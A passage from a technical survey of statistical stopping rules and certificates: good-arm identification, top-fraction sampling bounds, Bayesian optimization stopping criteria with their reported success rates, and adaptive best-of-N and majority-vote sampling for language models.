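All these results assume that the list of options is fixed before the search. The formulas depend on K, and the certificate compares the winner only with the plans on the list. If an engineer sees the early scores and designs an eleventh plan, that plan needs its own runs and its own share of δ. If the engineer changes plan 4 halfway through, the new version needs them too, because the earlier scores came from the old version.

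A list of options can also be too long to write down, as when each option is a plan made of many decisions in a row. One solution is to run a small search at each decision point. Even-Dar and colleagues do this for the states of a decision process with random transitions, and Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026) do it at each step of a two-player game in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*. But errors accumulate from one decision to the next, so each small search needs a much smaller tolerance and error probability than the overall search.

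The proofs also require every run of a plan to be an independent draw with the same mean. Suppose a software update halfway through makes the simulated traffic heavier and lowers every score by 0.1. If the company has been running the ten plans in rotation, all ten averages fall by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. But if an adaptive rule ran plan 3 mostly before the update and plan 7 mostly after it, plan 3 will look almost 0.1 better than plan 7 even when the two are equally good. The methods that save the most runs are therefore more exposed to drift than rotation is.

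Every inequality here concerns only the mean of the score that the simulator returns. If that score leaves out drivers' overtime, the certified plan may be within 0.1 of the best on punctuality and still require the most overtime of the ten. Additional runs would not reveal this, because they would only make the company more certain about punctuality.

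## Settling for a threshold or a top fraction

Suppose the company now has a program that generates thousands of routing plans instead of ten. It must still run every plan on the list to certify that its choice is within ε of the best. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2019) point out in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* that this holds even when good plans are common. If half the list is within ε of the best, a handful of random picks will almost certainly include a good plan, but the company can't certify that plan without running all the others.

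One example is a *New Yorker* caption contest with 9,061 entries, which readers had rated funny or unfunny. In a simulated search, a standard algorithm needed several million ratings to certify that a caption was within about 0.32 of the best on a scale from 0 to 1. If a program never runs out of new plans, no number of runs is enough to certify that a plan is close to the best, unless the company knows something about the plans it hasn't tried.

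*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) gives an example in which finding a good enough plan takes far fewer tries than finding the best one. One run reveals a plan's score without noise, and each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With K plans, the chance that the first t tries include the best one is at most t/K, which is close to zero when K is much larger than t. Accepting the first plan that scores at least 1 − ε takes about 1/ε tries on average, however many plans there are, so about ten tries for ε = 0.1. Because scores are known not to exceed 1, any plan that scores at least 0.9 must be within 0.1 of the best.

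Some popular algorithms, including Thompson sampling, don't settle for a good enough plan. Thompson sampling picks each plan with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. On an endless list, some untried plan is always better than anything found, so the algorithm never runs the same plan twice. Russo and Van Roy modify it to seek the first plan that is good enough instead of the best one. If each result counts 1% less than the one before, this change reduces the total expected shortfall from the best possible score from 50 to at most 10.

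### Certifying that a plan reaches a threshold

Kano, Honda and colleagues (2017), in *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback*, call an option good if its mean is at least a threshold ξ. After each run of a plan, their procedure computes the bounds

average ± √( ln(4KN²/δ) / (2N) )

where N is the number of runs that plan has had. If the lower bound reaches ξ, the procedure outputs the plan as good. If the upper bound falls below ξ, it drops the plan. Once it has output or dropped every plan, it returns the symbol ⊥, meaning that no good plans remain. The N² inside the logarithm makes these bounds anytime-valid.

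The guarantee limits the probability of error to δ, whether or not any plan is good. If at least one plan is good, an error means that a company that wants one plan gets a bad plan or none. If no plan is good, an error means that the procedure names one anyway.

The number of runs a plan needs depends mainly on the gap between its true mean and the threshold. For ten plans, a threshold of 0.7 and δ = 0.05, a plan whose observed average stays close to its true mean needs roughly the following number of runs.

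| Plan's true mean | Runs to certify it above 0.7 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 220 |
| 0.80 | 1,030 |
| 0.75 | 4,700 |
| 0.71 | 153,000 |

Rejecting a plan whose mean is below the threshold takes as many runs as certifying one whose mean is the same distance above it. If nine plans have means of 0.5 and the tenth has a mean of 0.69, the company needs about 155,000 runs to establish that none is good, and all but 2,000 of them go to the tenth plan.

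When a clearly good plan exists, the company can avoid most of this by leaving the borderline plans unresolved. Kano and colleagues' sampling rule mostly runs the current leader. In simulations, including some based on trials of rheumatoid arthritis drugs, it did better than a rule designed to sort every option into good or bad. The sorting rule concentrates on the options that are hardest to place, which wastes runs if one good plan is enough.

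They also prove a lower bound. If the best plan has a mean of 0.8 and every run scores either 0 or 1, any valid procedure needs at least about 39 · ln(1/δ) runs when δ is very small, and theirs needs at most about 50 · ln(1/δ). At δ = 0.05, the second formula gives only about 150 runs. The other 880 or so runs in the table are needed because there are ten plans and the procedure checks after every run. These extra runs become a negligible share of the total as δ approaches 0.

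A plan with a mean of exactly 0.7 is good by definition, but the search will probably never reach a decision on it. Jiang, Hatano and Takimoto (2025), in *Multi-Objective Good Arm Identification with Bandit Feedback*, solve this by allowing a tolerance ε. If some plan reaches the threshold, their procedure must name a plan at most ε below it. If no plan comes within ε of the threshold, it must return ⊥. If the best plan is below the threshold but within ε of it, either answer counts as correct. With ε = 0.05, the company could accept the plan at 0.69 after about 7,600 runs.

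Their procedure also handles several thresholds at once, such as a minimum for punctuality and a maximum for drivers' overtime. It scores each plan by its worst shortfall across them. The number of runs needed grows only logarithmically with the number of thresholds, so adding an overtime limit requires few extra runs unless plans fall close to that limit.

### Long lists and endless ones

A threshold certificate depends only on the chosen plan's own runs, so finding a plan that earns one takes fewer runs when good plans are common. If 500 of 10,000 plans reach the threshold, the company can expect to test about 20 randomly chosen plans to find a good one. In general, if m of n options are good, finding k of them requires testing on the order of k · n/m options. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson prove that no procedure can do much better, and their algorithm comes close to this limit without taking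 m as an input. In a simulated screen of 13,071 fruit-fly genes, it found genes above the threshold much faster than an algorithm designed to find all of them.

If the list of candidates is endless, there is no K to put into the formula. The company can instead give each new candidate a smaller share of δ than the last, as it did earlier for repeated looks. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) analyzes a method of this kind. Suppose a plan is acceptable if it fails on at most 1% of simulated days. The company tests each candidate on a fresh batch of days and accepts the first one that never fails. For δ = 0.05, one version of the method needs a batch of 350 days for the first candidate and 1,271 for the hundredth, so the batches grow slowly even in a long search.

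A search like this can also find nothing even when acceptable solutions exist. In one of Alamo and colleagues' examples, the limit is a 10% failure rate and the best candidate fails 7.4% of the time. At δ = 0.0001, their formula gives less than a 2% chance that any candidate passes a failure-free test in the first million attempts, because the batches are so large that even an acceptable candidate nearly always fails at least once. Their remedy is to allow more failures per batch as the search goes on, with larger batches to match.

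### Someone has to choose the threshold

None of these procedures can determine what the threshold should be. Sometimes the problem supplies one. Kano and colleagues mention a shop that emails product recommendations, where advertising isn't worth its cost if the chance of a purchase is too low. Otherwise, someone has to judge how good a solution needs to be.

*Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) leaves the threshold for the decision-maker to set. It distinguishes "satisfaction", which means reaching the threshold, from "sufficiency", which means being confident enough, in the Bayesian sense, of having reached it. An agent that demands certainty never stops exploring, while one that accepts a confidence of 1 − δ settles on acceptable options after a finite time. If the threshold is higher than the best option's mean reward, no option can satisfy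 the agent.

Reverdy and colleagues define eight objectives, half of which apply the threshold to single results instead of the mean, which can reverse how two plans rank. Suppose one plan has a mean daily score of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has a mean of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If daily scores are roughly normally distributed, the first plan reaches a threshold of 0.65 on about 77% of days and the second on about 98%. A company that has promised its customers a minimum level of service should probably choose the second.

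Russo and Van Roy show how to calculate the standard. A lower standard means somewhat worse performance on every later day, but finding an option that meets it takes less information. In their example with evenly spread scores, identifying the best of a million plans takes about 20 bits of information, while identifying the first plan within 0.1 of the top takes about 4.7 bits, however long the list. One can then set the standard by weighing the permanent loss in performance against the learning required. But someone still has to judge what prior over scores to use and how much to discount later results.

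As far as the error probability is concerned, the company can choose the threshold after seeing data. Kano and colleagues' bounds hold simultaneously for all plans and all looks, so a plan with a lower bound of 0.74 has a valid certificate for every threshold up to 0.74. If the company first asked for 0.8 and gave up, it can truthfully certify 0.74 instead. Readers of the certificate should still ask what the original target was.

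Even a well-chosen threshold gives no information about what else was available. The company might stop at a plan scoring 0.74 when a few more draws from the program would have produced one scoring 0.95.

### The top 1% in 299 draws

A company that doesn't know what score to require can instead require a plan that ranks in a chosen top fraction of the reference distribution, which is the distribution of plans the program produces. The company draws n plans independently from the program, scores them all and keeps the best. For now, we assume that scoring involves no noise.

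Each draw has a probability of 1 − α of falling outside the top fraction α. The best of the n plans falls outside only if all of them do, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Setting this to at most δ and taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − α))

For the top 1% at 95% confidence, this is 2.996 / 0.01005, or about 298.1, so 299 draws are enough.

| Standard | 95% confidence | 99% | 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
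| Top 5% | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| Top 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| Top 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| Top 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

Each tenfold improvement in rank takes about ten times as many draws.

The number of possible plans doesn't appear in the formula. If a plan had 20 settings with ten possible values each, there would be 10²⁰ possible plans, and 299 random draws would still be enough. Best-of-N sampling from a language model is the same procedure with answers in place of plans. A quantilizer picks at random within the top fraction instead of keeping the single best.

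Chen and Zhou (1999), in *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms*, prove that no smaller n is enough if some score exactly separates the top fraction α of the distribution from the rest. When many plans tie, such a score may not exist, and fewer draws can be enough. They also consider constraints, such as legal limits on drivers' hours. If only one generated plan in ten respects those limits, the company can keep drawing until it has 299 legal plans, which takes 2,990 draws on average. The certificate then refers to the top 1% of legal plans, and the company never has to estimate how rare legal plans are.

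The certificate still holds if an engineer later improves the best of the 299 plans. They can use any method and optimize as much as they like, and the result is still in the top 1% as long as its score doesn't fall.

### Where the formula came from

Control engineers developed this approach in the 1990s. A controller is a rule that steers a machine, and a good one keeps the machine stable even when its physical properties differ somewhat from the designer's model. Many such design problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. In *Randomized algorithms for robust controller synthesis using statistical learning theory*, Vidyasagar (1999) concluded that engineers had to redefine "solving" a problem and settle for approximate solutions.

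In *Application of Statistical Learning Control to the Design of a Fixed-Order Controller*, Ariola, Koltchinskii and Abdallah (2012) set out Vidyasagar's definitions, where the aim is a low cost instead of a high score.

- An approximate near minimum is within ε of the lowest possible cost.
- A probable near minimum to level α is a cost that no design can beat, except for designs in a set that makes up at most a fraction α of the reference distribution.
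- A probably approximate near minimum allows both kinds of slack.

The third definition is needed when scores are noisy, as they are in the company's simulator. Half of δ then covers the chance that no draw is in the top fraction, and the other half covers errors in the plans' average scores. For the top 1% at 95% confidence, the number of plans rises from 299 to 368. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, each plan needs 2,059 runs to put every average within 0.05 of its true mean. The total is about 758,000 runs, mostly because each plan has to be measured so many times. Even then, the certified plan may still be up to 0.1 below the cutoff for the top 1%.

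Measurement was also the bottleneck in control design. According to Ariola and colleagues, Vidyasagar calculated that one design problem needed more than two million samples, then used 200 and acknowledged that the guarantees no longer held. Their method checks as the data come in whether the sample is already large enough.

The same formula can bound the fraction of a distribution that has some property. Vidyasagar and Blondel (2001), in *Probabilistic solutions to some NP-hard matrix problems*, use it to test whether a system is stable for every combination of physical properties within given ranges. If 299 random combinations are all stable, then at least 99% of combinations are, with 95% confidence. Similarly, if the company's search fails because 299 plans all score below 0.7, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the program's plans reach 0.7, though it can't conclude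 that none do. Alamo and colleagues describe another use. If the company runs one fixed plan on 299 random days, it can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of days are worse than the worst it saw.

### One solution in 10,000

Suppose one solution in 10,000 is worth 100 and all the others are worth 1. The chance that 299 draws miss the valuable one is 0.9999²⁹⁹, or about 97%. The company then ends up with a solution worth 1. The top-1% certificate is still correct, because only 0.01% of the distribution is better, but it would have been correct for the first draw too. If the ordinary solutions instead varied evenly between 0.9 and 1, the 299 draws would most likely only raise the result from about 0.95 to 0.999.

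Raising the confidence to 99.9% barely helps, because the company makes 688 draws and still misses the valuable solution 93% of the time. Finding it with 95% probability takes 29,956 draws, which the company would make only if it had a reason to ask for the top 0.01%. A threshold has a similar weakness. A threshold of 50 would keep the search going until it found the valuable solution, after 10,000 draws on average, while a threshold of 1 would end it at the first draw. The company would have no reason to choose 50 from the first few hundred scores. Ariola and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that "nothing can be said in practice" about how far the result is from the true optimum.

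Their own experiment shows the opposite problem, that a solution can rank high when most of the options are bad. They wanted a simple controller for a flexible beam, in the top 0.1% at 95% confidence, and generated 3,688 controllers at random. Only 15, about 0.4%, met the basic performance requirement, so a controller could have ranked in the top 1% and still been unacceptable. The one they selected did work. By a standard measure, it stayed stable over a slightly wider range of conditions than a more complex textbook design, though that design was not made for this purpose. But the selected controller's rank depends on the ranges from which they drew the parameters, which they call arbitrary. Much wider ranges might have raised or lowered its rank without changing its performance.

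How close a solution in a top fraction comes to the best score depends on how the scores are distributed. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, everything in the top 1% is within 0.01 of the best. In the example with the rare valuable solution, nearly everything in the top 1% scores 99 below the best. A sample of 299 misses that solution 97% of the time, so sampling seldom reveals whether one exists.

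## Guarantees that rest on a model of the objective

To certify that a plan is close to the best of an endless list, the company has to assume something about the plans it hasn't tried. It usually assumes that similar plans get similar scores. If vans leaving at 6:00 and at 6:10 do about equally well, then vans leaving at 6:05 probably do too, and the company doesn't need to simulate them.

Bayesian optimization builds a search on this assumption. It fits a probability model to the scores so far, uses the model to choose the next option, evaluates that option and updates the model. Engineers use it when each evaluation takes a lot of time or money. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) mentions tuning machine-learning systems, controlling robots and designing materials as uses. The model can also help engineers decide when to stop the search.

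### Predicting the scores of untried plans

The model is usually a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Here, each function gives a score for every possible departure time. The scores at any finite set of times follow a joint normal distribution, and a formula called the kernel sets how strongly they are correlated. Under one common kernel, the scores at two times a distance d apart have a correlation of exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)). The length scale ℓ determines how far apart two times must be before their scores are nearly uncorrelated.

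Suppose scores have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 before any testing. The company tests departures at 6:00 and 8:00, with enough runs that noise hardly matters, and both score 0.7. The prediction for 7:00 depends on the length scale.

| Length scale | Predicted score at 7:00 | Standard deviation | Chance that 7:00 scores above 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 0.63 | 0.098 | About 4% |
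| 2 hours | 0.71 | 0.017 | About 1 in 8 million |

Both rows use the same data, but with the longer length scale, the company could almost rule out a much better plan at 7:00 without testing it.

Most searches of this kind run until a fixed budget is gone, but some rules can stop them sooner. In *Automatic termination for hyperparameter optimization*, Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2022) proposed ending the search when the highest upper confidence bound for any option is only slightly above the highest lower bound among the tested options. Xie and colleagues' rule stops when no untested option has an expected improvement worth the cost of evaluating it. They prove that, averaged over functions drawn from the model, the final shortfall plus the money spent is no greater than if the search had stopped after its first evaluation. Neither rule directly computes the probability that the current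 solution is good enough.

### Wilson's rule

*Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (Wilson, 2024) estimates that probability by simulation after each evaluation. "Regret" means how far a solution falls below the best.

1. Fit the Gaussian process to all the scores so far, and take the tested plan with the highest predicted score as the candidate.
2. Draw a whole function at random from the fitted process. It passes close to the observed scores and varies between them as much as the kernel allows.
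3. Find the highest point of that function with a numerical optimizer, and check whether the candidate's value on the same function is within ε of it.
4. Repeat with fresh draws, and count the share in which the candidate passes.
5. If the share is high enough, stop and return the candidate. Otherwise, evaluate another plan.

Using the same draw for the candidate and the best plan matters because the errors in their predicted scores are related. If a draw puts every score 0.05 higher than predicted, the candidate's shortfall doesn't change. The rule based on confidence bounds doesn't account for this, because it compares an optimistic value for one plan with a pessimistic value for another. In Wilson's tests with noisier scores, that rule typically used the whole budget even when the model was correct.

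The error probability δ has to cover two risks, so Wilson splits it into δ_mod and δ_est. The first, δ_mod, limits the risk that the real function is among those the model could generate on which the candidate isn't good enough. The share of passing draws is also only an estimate, which could be too high by luck, and δ_est limits the chance of stopping for that reason. With δ = 0.05 split evenly, the share must reach 97.5%, and the chance of ever stopping on a lucky overestimate is at most 2.5%. Despite the name δ_mod, neither part of δ covers the risk that the model is wrong.

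To control estimation error, the procedure starts with 64 draws and computes a confidence interval for the true share. The search continues if the interval lies entirely below 97.5% and ends if it lies entirely above. If the interval contains 97.5%, the procedure increases the number of draws by half, to 96, then 144, and so on. Each check gets its own small part of δ_est, so the union bound covers them all.

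Deciding to continue usually takes few draws; 64 are enough if only half of them pass. Deciding to stop takes many more, because the whole interval has to fit between 97.5% and 100%. With Wilson's settings and a limit of 128 evaluations, it takes 729 draws, of which at least 728 must pass. Wilson capped the number of draws at 1,000 to save computing time and used the raw share of passing draws when a check reached the cap. A decision to stop made at the cap therefore lacks the guarantee against estimation error.

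Wilson proves that the search eventually stops if the kernel is smooth enough and the search keeps testing plans in every region. Uncertainty then shrinks everywhere, until the candidate is good enough in nearly all draws. The returned solution is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ under the model. The proof assumes exact draws and perfect optimization of each one. In practice both are approximate, and Wilson's first results suggest that the resulting errors are small.

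### How often Wilson's rule kept its promise

Wilson tested the rule with a target of 95%, running 100 searches on nearly every problem. When the functions were draws from a Gaussian process with known settings, between 96% and 100% of searches returned a good enough solution. The rule needed about as many evaluations as the best fixed budget chosen in hindsight.

Outside such tests, nobody knows the right length scale, so the software estimates it from the same scores it uses for the search. With estimated settings, the success rate on four-dimensional draws from a Gaussian process fell to 88% with little noise and 92% with more. Some of the fitted models underestimated how much the function varied, and the searches stopped too early.

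The worst result came from Hartmann-6, a standard test function with six inputs, where only 64% of searches succeeded. In a third of all searches, the fitted model was too smooth and the search settled on a local optimum 0.12 worse than the true one, just outside the tolerance of 0.1. Longer searches would hardly have helped, since even a stopping rule given the true optimum could have succeeded in only 67% of cases. Even so, the typical search ended with a certificate after 40 evaluations, and more than a third of the certificates were false.

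In tests on two real tuning problems, the rule succeeded in all 50 searches for a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits and in 99% of searches for a program that predicts people's income bracket. Wilson advises taking these results "with a grain of salt" because both problems were easy. The typical search found a good enough solution within its first five trials, which were random, so even a poor stopping rule would often have succeeded.

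### A tighter bound for GP-UCB

*Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Wang and Wei, 2026) avoids simulation by using a property of GP-UCB, a popular search method. For every plan x, GP-UCB adds √β times the standard deviation σ(x) to the predicted score μ(x). It then evaluates the plan with the highest total, which may be promising or merely uncertain.

Suppose that every plan's true score is within √β standard deviations of its prediction. If x is the plan that GP-UCB has just chosen, no plan can score more than μ(x) + √β · σ(x), because that is the highest upper bound of all. The chosen plan itself scores at least μ(x) − √β · σ(x). Subtracting one from the other gives

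shortfall of x ≤ 2 · √β · σ(x)

The search can therefore stop once the uncertainty about its latest choice is small enough. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) proved a bound of this form, with a small extra term because the proof uses a fine grid to cover a continuous range of plans.

The multiplier √β is large because the upper bound has to hold across the whole grid at once. The lower bound has to hold for only one plan, so Wang and colleagues give it a smaller multiplier. In one example with four settings to tune, the multiplier in the lower bound falls from 10.2 to 3.7 after 20 evaluations. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the bound on the shortfall drops from 0.20 to 0.14. They also replace two-sided intervals with one-sided ones and, after each evaluation, recalculate how best to divide δ among the parts of the proof. In their experiments, the new bound was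 never wider than the old one, and its median width was 36% smaller.

The bound is anytime-valid and involves no random sampling, so it has no estimation risk. But the proof assumes that the objective is a random draw from a Gaussian process with a known kernel, that the noise is normally distributed, and that two known constants limit how steep the objective is likely to be.

When the kernel was known, every search succeeded, but the criterion saved few evaluations on the harder problems. With six inputs and the lower of two noise levels, searches ended on average at evaluation 483 out of 512, and only 12 of the 50 searches met the criterion. A rule based on perfect knowledge would have stopped after about ten evaluations. With multipliers like those in the example, a tolerance of 0.1 requires a standard deviation of about 0.007, and reaching that takes far longer than finding a good solution.

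The table shows the share of searches that ended with a solution within ε of the best. The target was 95% throughout.

| Objective | Wilson's rule, tested by Wilson | Wilson's rule, tested by Wang and colleagues | GP-UCB criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawn from the model, settings known | 96–100% | 92–98% | 100% |
| Drawn from the model, settings fitted, 2 inputs | – | 86–88% | 92–94% |
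| Same, 4 inputs | 88–92% | – | – |
| Same, 6 inputs | – | 18–20% | 60–72% |
| Standard test functions | 64–100% | 42–96% | 42–100% |
| Real tuning problems | 99–100% | 60–62% | 76–78% |

The real tuning problems in the last two columns were a random forest that classifies handwritten digits and a support vector machine that classifies pictures of clothing. Even when Wang and colleagues let the searches use their whole budget, only 94% succeeded on the first problem and 88% on the second. Early stopping under the GP-UCB criterion therefore accounts for 16 of the 22 percentage points lost on the first and 12 of the 24 lost on the second.

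With six inputs, the performance of Wilson's rule depended heavily on the fitted settings. With the correct settings, it stopped after 14 to 16 evaluations on average and succeeded in at least 92% of searches. With fitted settings, it stopped after about eight evaluations, five of which were starting points, and succeeded in at most 20% of searches. Eight scores are very few for estimating length scales in six dimensions. Xie and colleagues didn't let any stopping rule act during the first 20 evaluations, because the fitted settings fluctuate so much early on. Wang and colleagues' tests clearly had no such waiting period, and they chose plans with GP-UCB, whereas Wilson used a different method. A careful user of Wilson's rule would probably succeed more than 20% of the time, but these results don't suggest that a waiting period alone would restore a 95% success rate.

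### "95% under the model"

These guarantees are Bayesian, with the model as the prior, so the 5% chance that a certificate is wrong is an average over functions drawn from the model. If the company's problems come from a different distribution, far more than 5% of its certificates may be wrong.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, changing δ to demand more confidence made little difference to the success rate. On the six-input problems with fitted settings, the success rates were 78% and 68% when they asked for 99% confidence, and 74% and 66% when they asked for 80%. The difference was small because δ limits a probability calculated inside the model, while most of the failures came from errors in the model. Accepting a worse solution helped far more. Doubling the tolerance to 0.2 gave success rates of 96% and 88%.

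A model can predict scores well and still be badly overconfident. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) compared kernels on a simple simulated system. With one family of kernels, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value at only about 34% of test points. A different kernel gave less accurate predictions, but its intervals covered 74.5%. Estimating the length scale from the data can cause the same problem. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) recounts a 2021 proof by Hadji and Szabó that, for many true functions, the actual coverage of such a model's credible sets tends to zero as data accumulate.

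A model's intervals can also be too wide. In a search over neural network designs, *Coverage You Can Steer* (2026) found that a Gaussian process's intervals contained the truth about 99% of the time, whatever level the user requested. Intervals that are too wide waste evaluations but don't produce false certificates.

Some wrong assumptions do less damage than others. Wang and colleagues tested their criterion on functions that were rougher than the kernel assumed, and all 200 searches that used it succeeded. However, those functions had only two inputs, and in half of the searches the smoothness was the only thing the model had wrong.

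Software can also lose a guarantee by departing from the proof. SafeOpt is a family of search methods that evaluate only options predicted to be safe, using a multiplier like √β. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), all earlier implementations known to its authors replaced the proven multiplier with a constant, usually 2, which voids the safety guarantee. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with such a constant on a fairly easy problem, and some runs evaluated unsafe options.

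### Relying less on the model

Wilson recommends starting from more cautious assumptions, with shorter length scales and larger variances, so that the model allows for peaks between the tested plans. Another option is to average over many plausible settings instead of using only the best-fitting ones. Both make early stops less likely but require more evaluations. The company can also test the kernel itself. Graziani and Ngom (2025), in *Kernel Model Validation*, describe a formal check based on the fact that a correct model's predictions follow a joint normal distribution. But a check can only use scores the company already has, so it would miss a narrow peak at 7:00 that does not affect the scores for 6:00 and 8:00.

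If the company knew an upper limit on the model's error, it could widen the confidence bounds to match. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2021) proves that a search with these wider bounds still works, but that in general no algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to the model's error. More data can't remove that loss. Even a perfect model describes only the scores it is fitted to, so a Gaussian process fitted to a language-model judge's ratings can "estimate the wrong objective precisely", as Wu (2026) warns in *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback*.

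The company can instead use the model to find a plan, then certify that plan without the model. Fresh runs of the final plan can certify its mean score, however bad the model was. If scoring is noise-free, starting Bayesian optimization from the best of 299 random plans also preserves the top-1% certificate. Only a claim to be within ε of the best possible plan needs the model.

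## Deciding when to stop sampling answers from a language model

A language model usually gives different answers when asked the same question several times, because it picks its words partly at random. Developers take advantage of this by drawing several answers and keeping one, which they commonly choose in one of two ways.

- Best-of-N sampling draws N answers, scores each with a reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. A reward model is a second model, often trained to predict which answers people prefer.
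- Majority voting, or self-consistency, draws N answers and returns the final answer that appears most often, even if its share is below half. It suits questions with a short final answer, such as a number.

Every answer takes computing time, and developers usually fix the number of answers, N, in advance, so an easy question gets as many as a hard one. A stopping rule can set the number separately for each question. With best-of-N, sampling should end when another answer is unlikely to raise the top score by enough to justify the extra computing time. With majority voting, it should end when the leading answer is almost certain to stay in the lead.

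If the reward model always gives the same answer the same score, the earlier formula for a top fraction applies, and the best of 299 answers is in the top 1% with 95% confidence. But that standard doesn't include the cost of generating the 299 answers.

### Pandora's box

In the 1970s, the economist Martin Weitzman analyzed a problem now known as Pandora's box. A person has several closed boxes, each containing a random reward. She pays to open each box, and she may stop at any time and keep the best reward found so far. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each answer from a language model as a box. Generating an answer costs c and reveals its score v.

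Suppose the best score so far is m. Another answer improves on it by v − m if v is higher than m, and by nothing otherwise. The average improvement is written E[(v − m)₊], and it shrinks as m rises. The "fair cap" τ is the score at which it exactly equals the cost of an answer:

E[(v − τ)₊] = c

Another answer is worth its cost, on average, until the best score reaches τ. It won't become worth its cost again later, because the best score can't fall. The optimal rule is therefore to stop at the first answer that scores at least τ.

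If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average improvement over τ is (1 − τ)²/2. Setting this equal to c = 0.005 gives (1 − τ)² = 0.01, so τ = 0.9. Each answer has a one in ten chance of reaching 0.9, so the search takes ten answers on average. The accepted answer scores 0.95 on average, and c adds up to 0.05 over ten answers.

| Rule (c = 0.005) | Average number of answers | Average top score | Score minus cost |
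| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop at the first score of 0.9 or more | 10 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| Best fixed number | 13 | 0.929 | 0.864 |
| Fixed number with the same average score | 19 | 0.950 | 0.855 |

The adaptive rule needs about half as many answers as a fixed design with the same average score, because it stops sampling after a lucky start. However, its workload is unpredictable, and about 12% of searches take more than 20 answers.

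The rule for evenly spread scores can also be used when scores are not evenly spread. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) replaces each score with its rank, meaning the share of the model's answers to that prompt that would score lower. Unless scores tie, ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever scale the reward model uses. With a penalty of c = 0.005 per answer, the rule then accepts the first answer in the top 10%. The penalty determines which top fraction to accept, but applying the rule requires knowing which score marks that fraction for the prompt.

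### Learning the distribution while sampling

In practice, nobody knows the distribution of scores for a new prompt. Kalayci and colleagues estimate the fair cap from the scores so far, add a margin for error, and stop once the best score exceeds this upper bound. An estimate that is too low would end the search too early, so the margin makes the rule tend to draw more answers.

The theory assumes that scores follow an exponential distribution with mean μ. The fair cap is μ · ln(μ/c), so an anytime-valid upper bound on the mean gives one on the fair cap. As long as the bounds hold, the rule's average loss compared with knowing the distribution is at most about μ, apart from logarithmic factors. This is a weak guarantee, since μ is the average score of a single answer. The published formula limits the margin on the mean to 50%, which is too narrow at the start. After one answer, 1.5 times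 the observed score is below the true mean 49% of the time. For δ = 0.05, the margin calculated without this limit doesn't drop below 50% until about 370 answers.

The version they tested is more practical but has no such proof. Reward model scores have very different scales on different prompts, so the method estimates the 99th percentile of scores for each prompt and uses it as a benchmark, κ. It does this by exponentiating the scores and fitting an exponential curve to those above the median. An answer that reaches the benchmark gets an "acceptance rate" of 1. An answer with a lower score, v, gets 2eᵛ/(eᵛ + e^κ), which is 0.54 for an answer one point below the benchmark. The user can set either a cost per answer or a target acceptance rate.

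Kalayci and colleagues tested the adaptive rule on 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm (instructions) and 100 from HH-RLHF (conversations about being helpful and harmless). They combined these prompts with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models, and drew 960 answers for each combination. For target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, the rule matched the average acceptance rate of fixed best-of-N with 15–35% fewer answers. The savings were largest for the strictest targets.

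*BEACON* (2025) takes a Bayesian approach to the same problem. It assumes normally distributed scores with an unknown mean and spread, updates its estimates after each answer, and weighs the expected gain from further answers against the compute needed to generate them.

All these rules work best when answers arrive one at a time, but a server can generate many at once, and ten answers in sequence may take ten times as long as ten in parallel. Jacobson and colleagues therefore allow at most two batches and choose the size of the second after seeing the scores in the first. If waiting time is ignored, their method matched the average rank of best-of-40 with 10% fewer answers in simulations based on real reward-model scores. If each prompt's score distribution had been known, the method would have saved 25%, and sampling one at a time would have saved almost 49%.

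The winner's bias again causes part of the loss. A simple estimate ranks the first batch's top answer too high, so the search stops too soon. Jacobson and colleagues correct for this with a model trained on other prompts.

None of these rules limits the chance that the chosen answer is bad. The δ in Kalayci and colleagues' theory covers only errors in estimating the fair cap. Everything else depends on whether the reward model's scores reflect what people want.

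### Certifying the most common answer

Majority voting needs no reward model and looks for the mode, the model's most probable answer. This resembles finding the best of ten plans, except that each sample comes from the model's whole distribution, so nobody can direct more samples to the close contenders. The list of possible answers may also be unknown and very long.

*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that certifies that a target answer, which the user must name in advance, is the mode. The procedure divides δ equally among three parts.

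1. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on the target against the current runner-up. Her wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ when the target appears and by 1 − λ when the rival appears. If the rival is at least as probable as the target, the game doesn't favor her, so by Ville's inequality her chance of ever reaching 3/δ dollars is at most δ/3.
2. A similar game gives a lower bound L on the target's probability.
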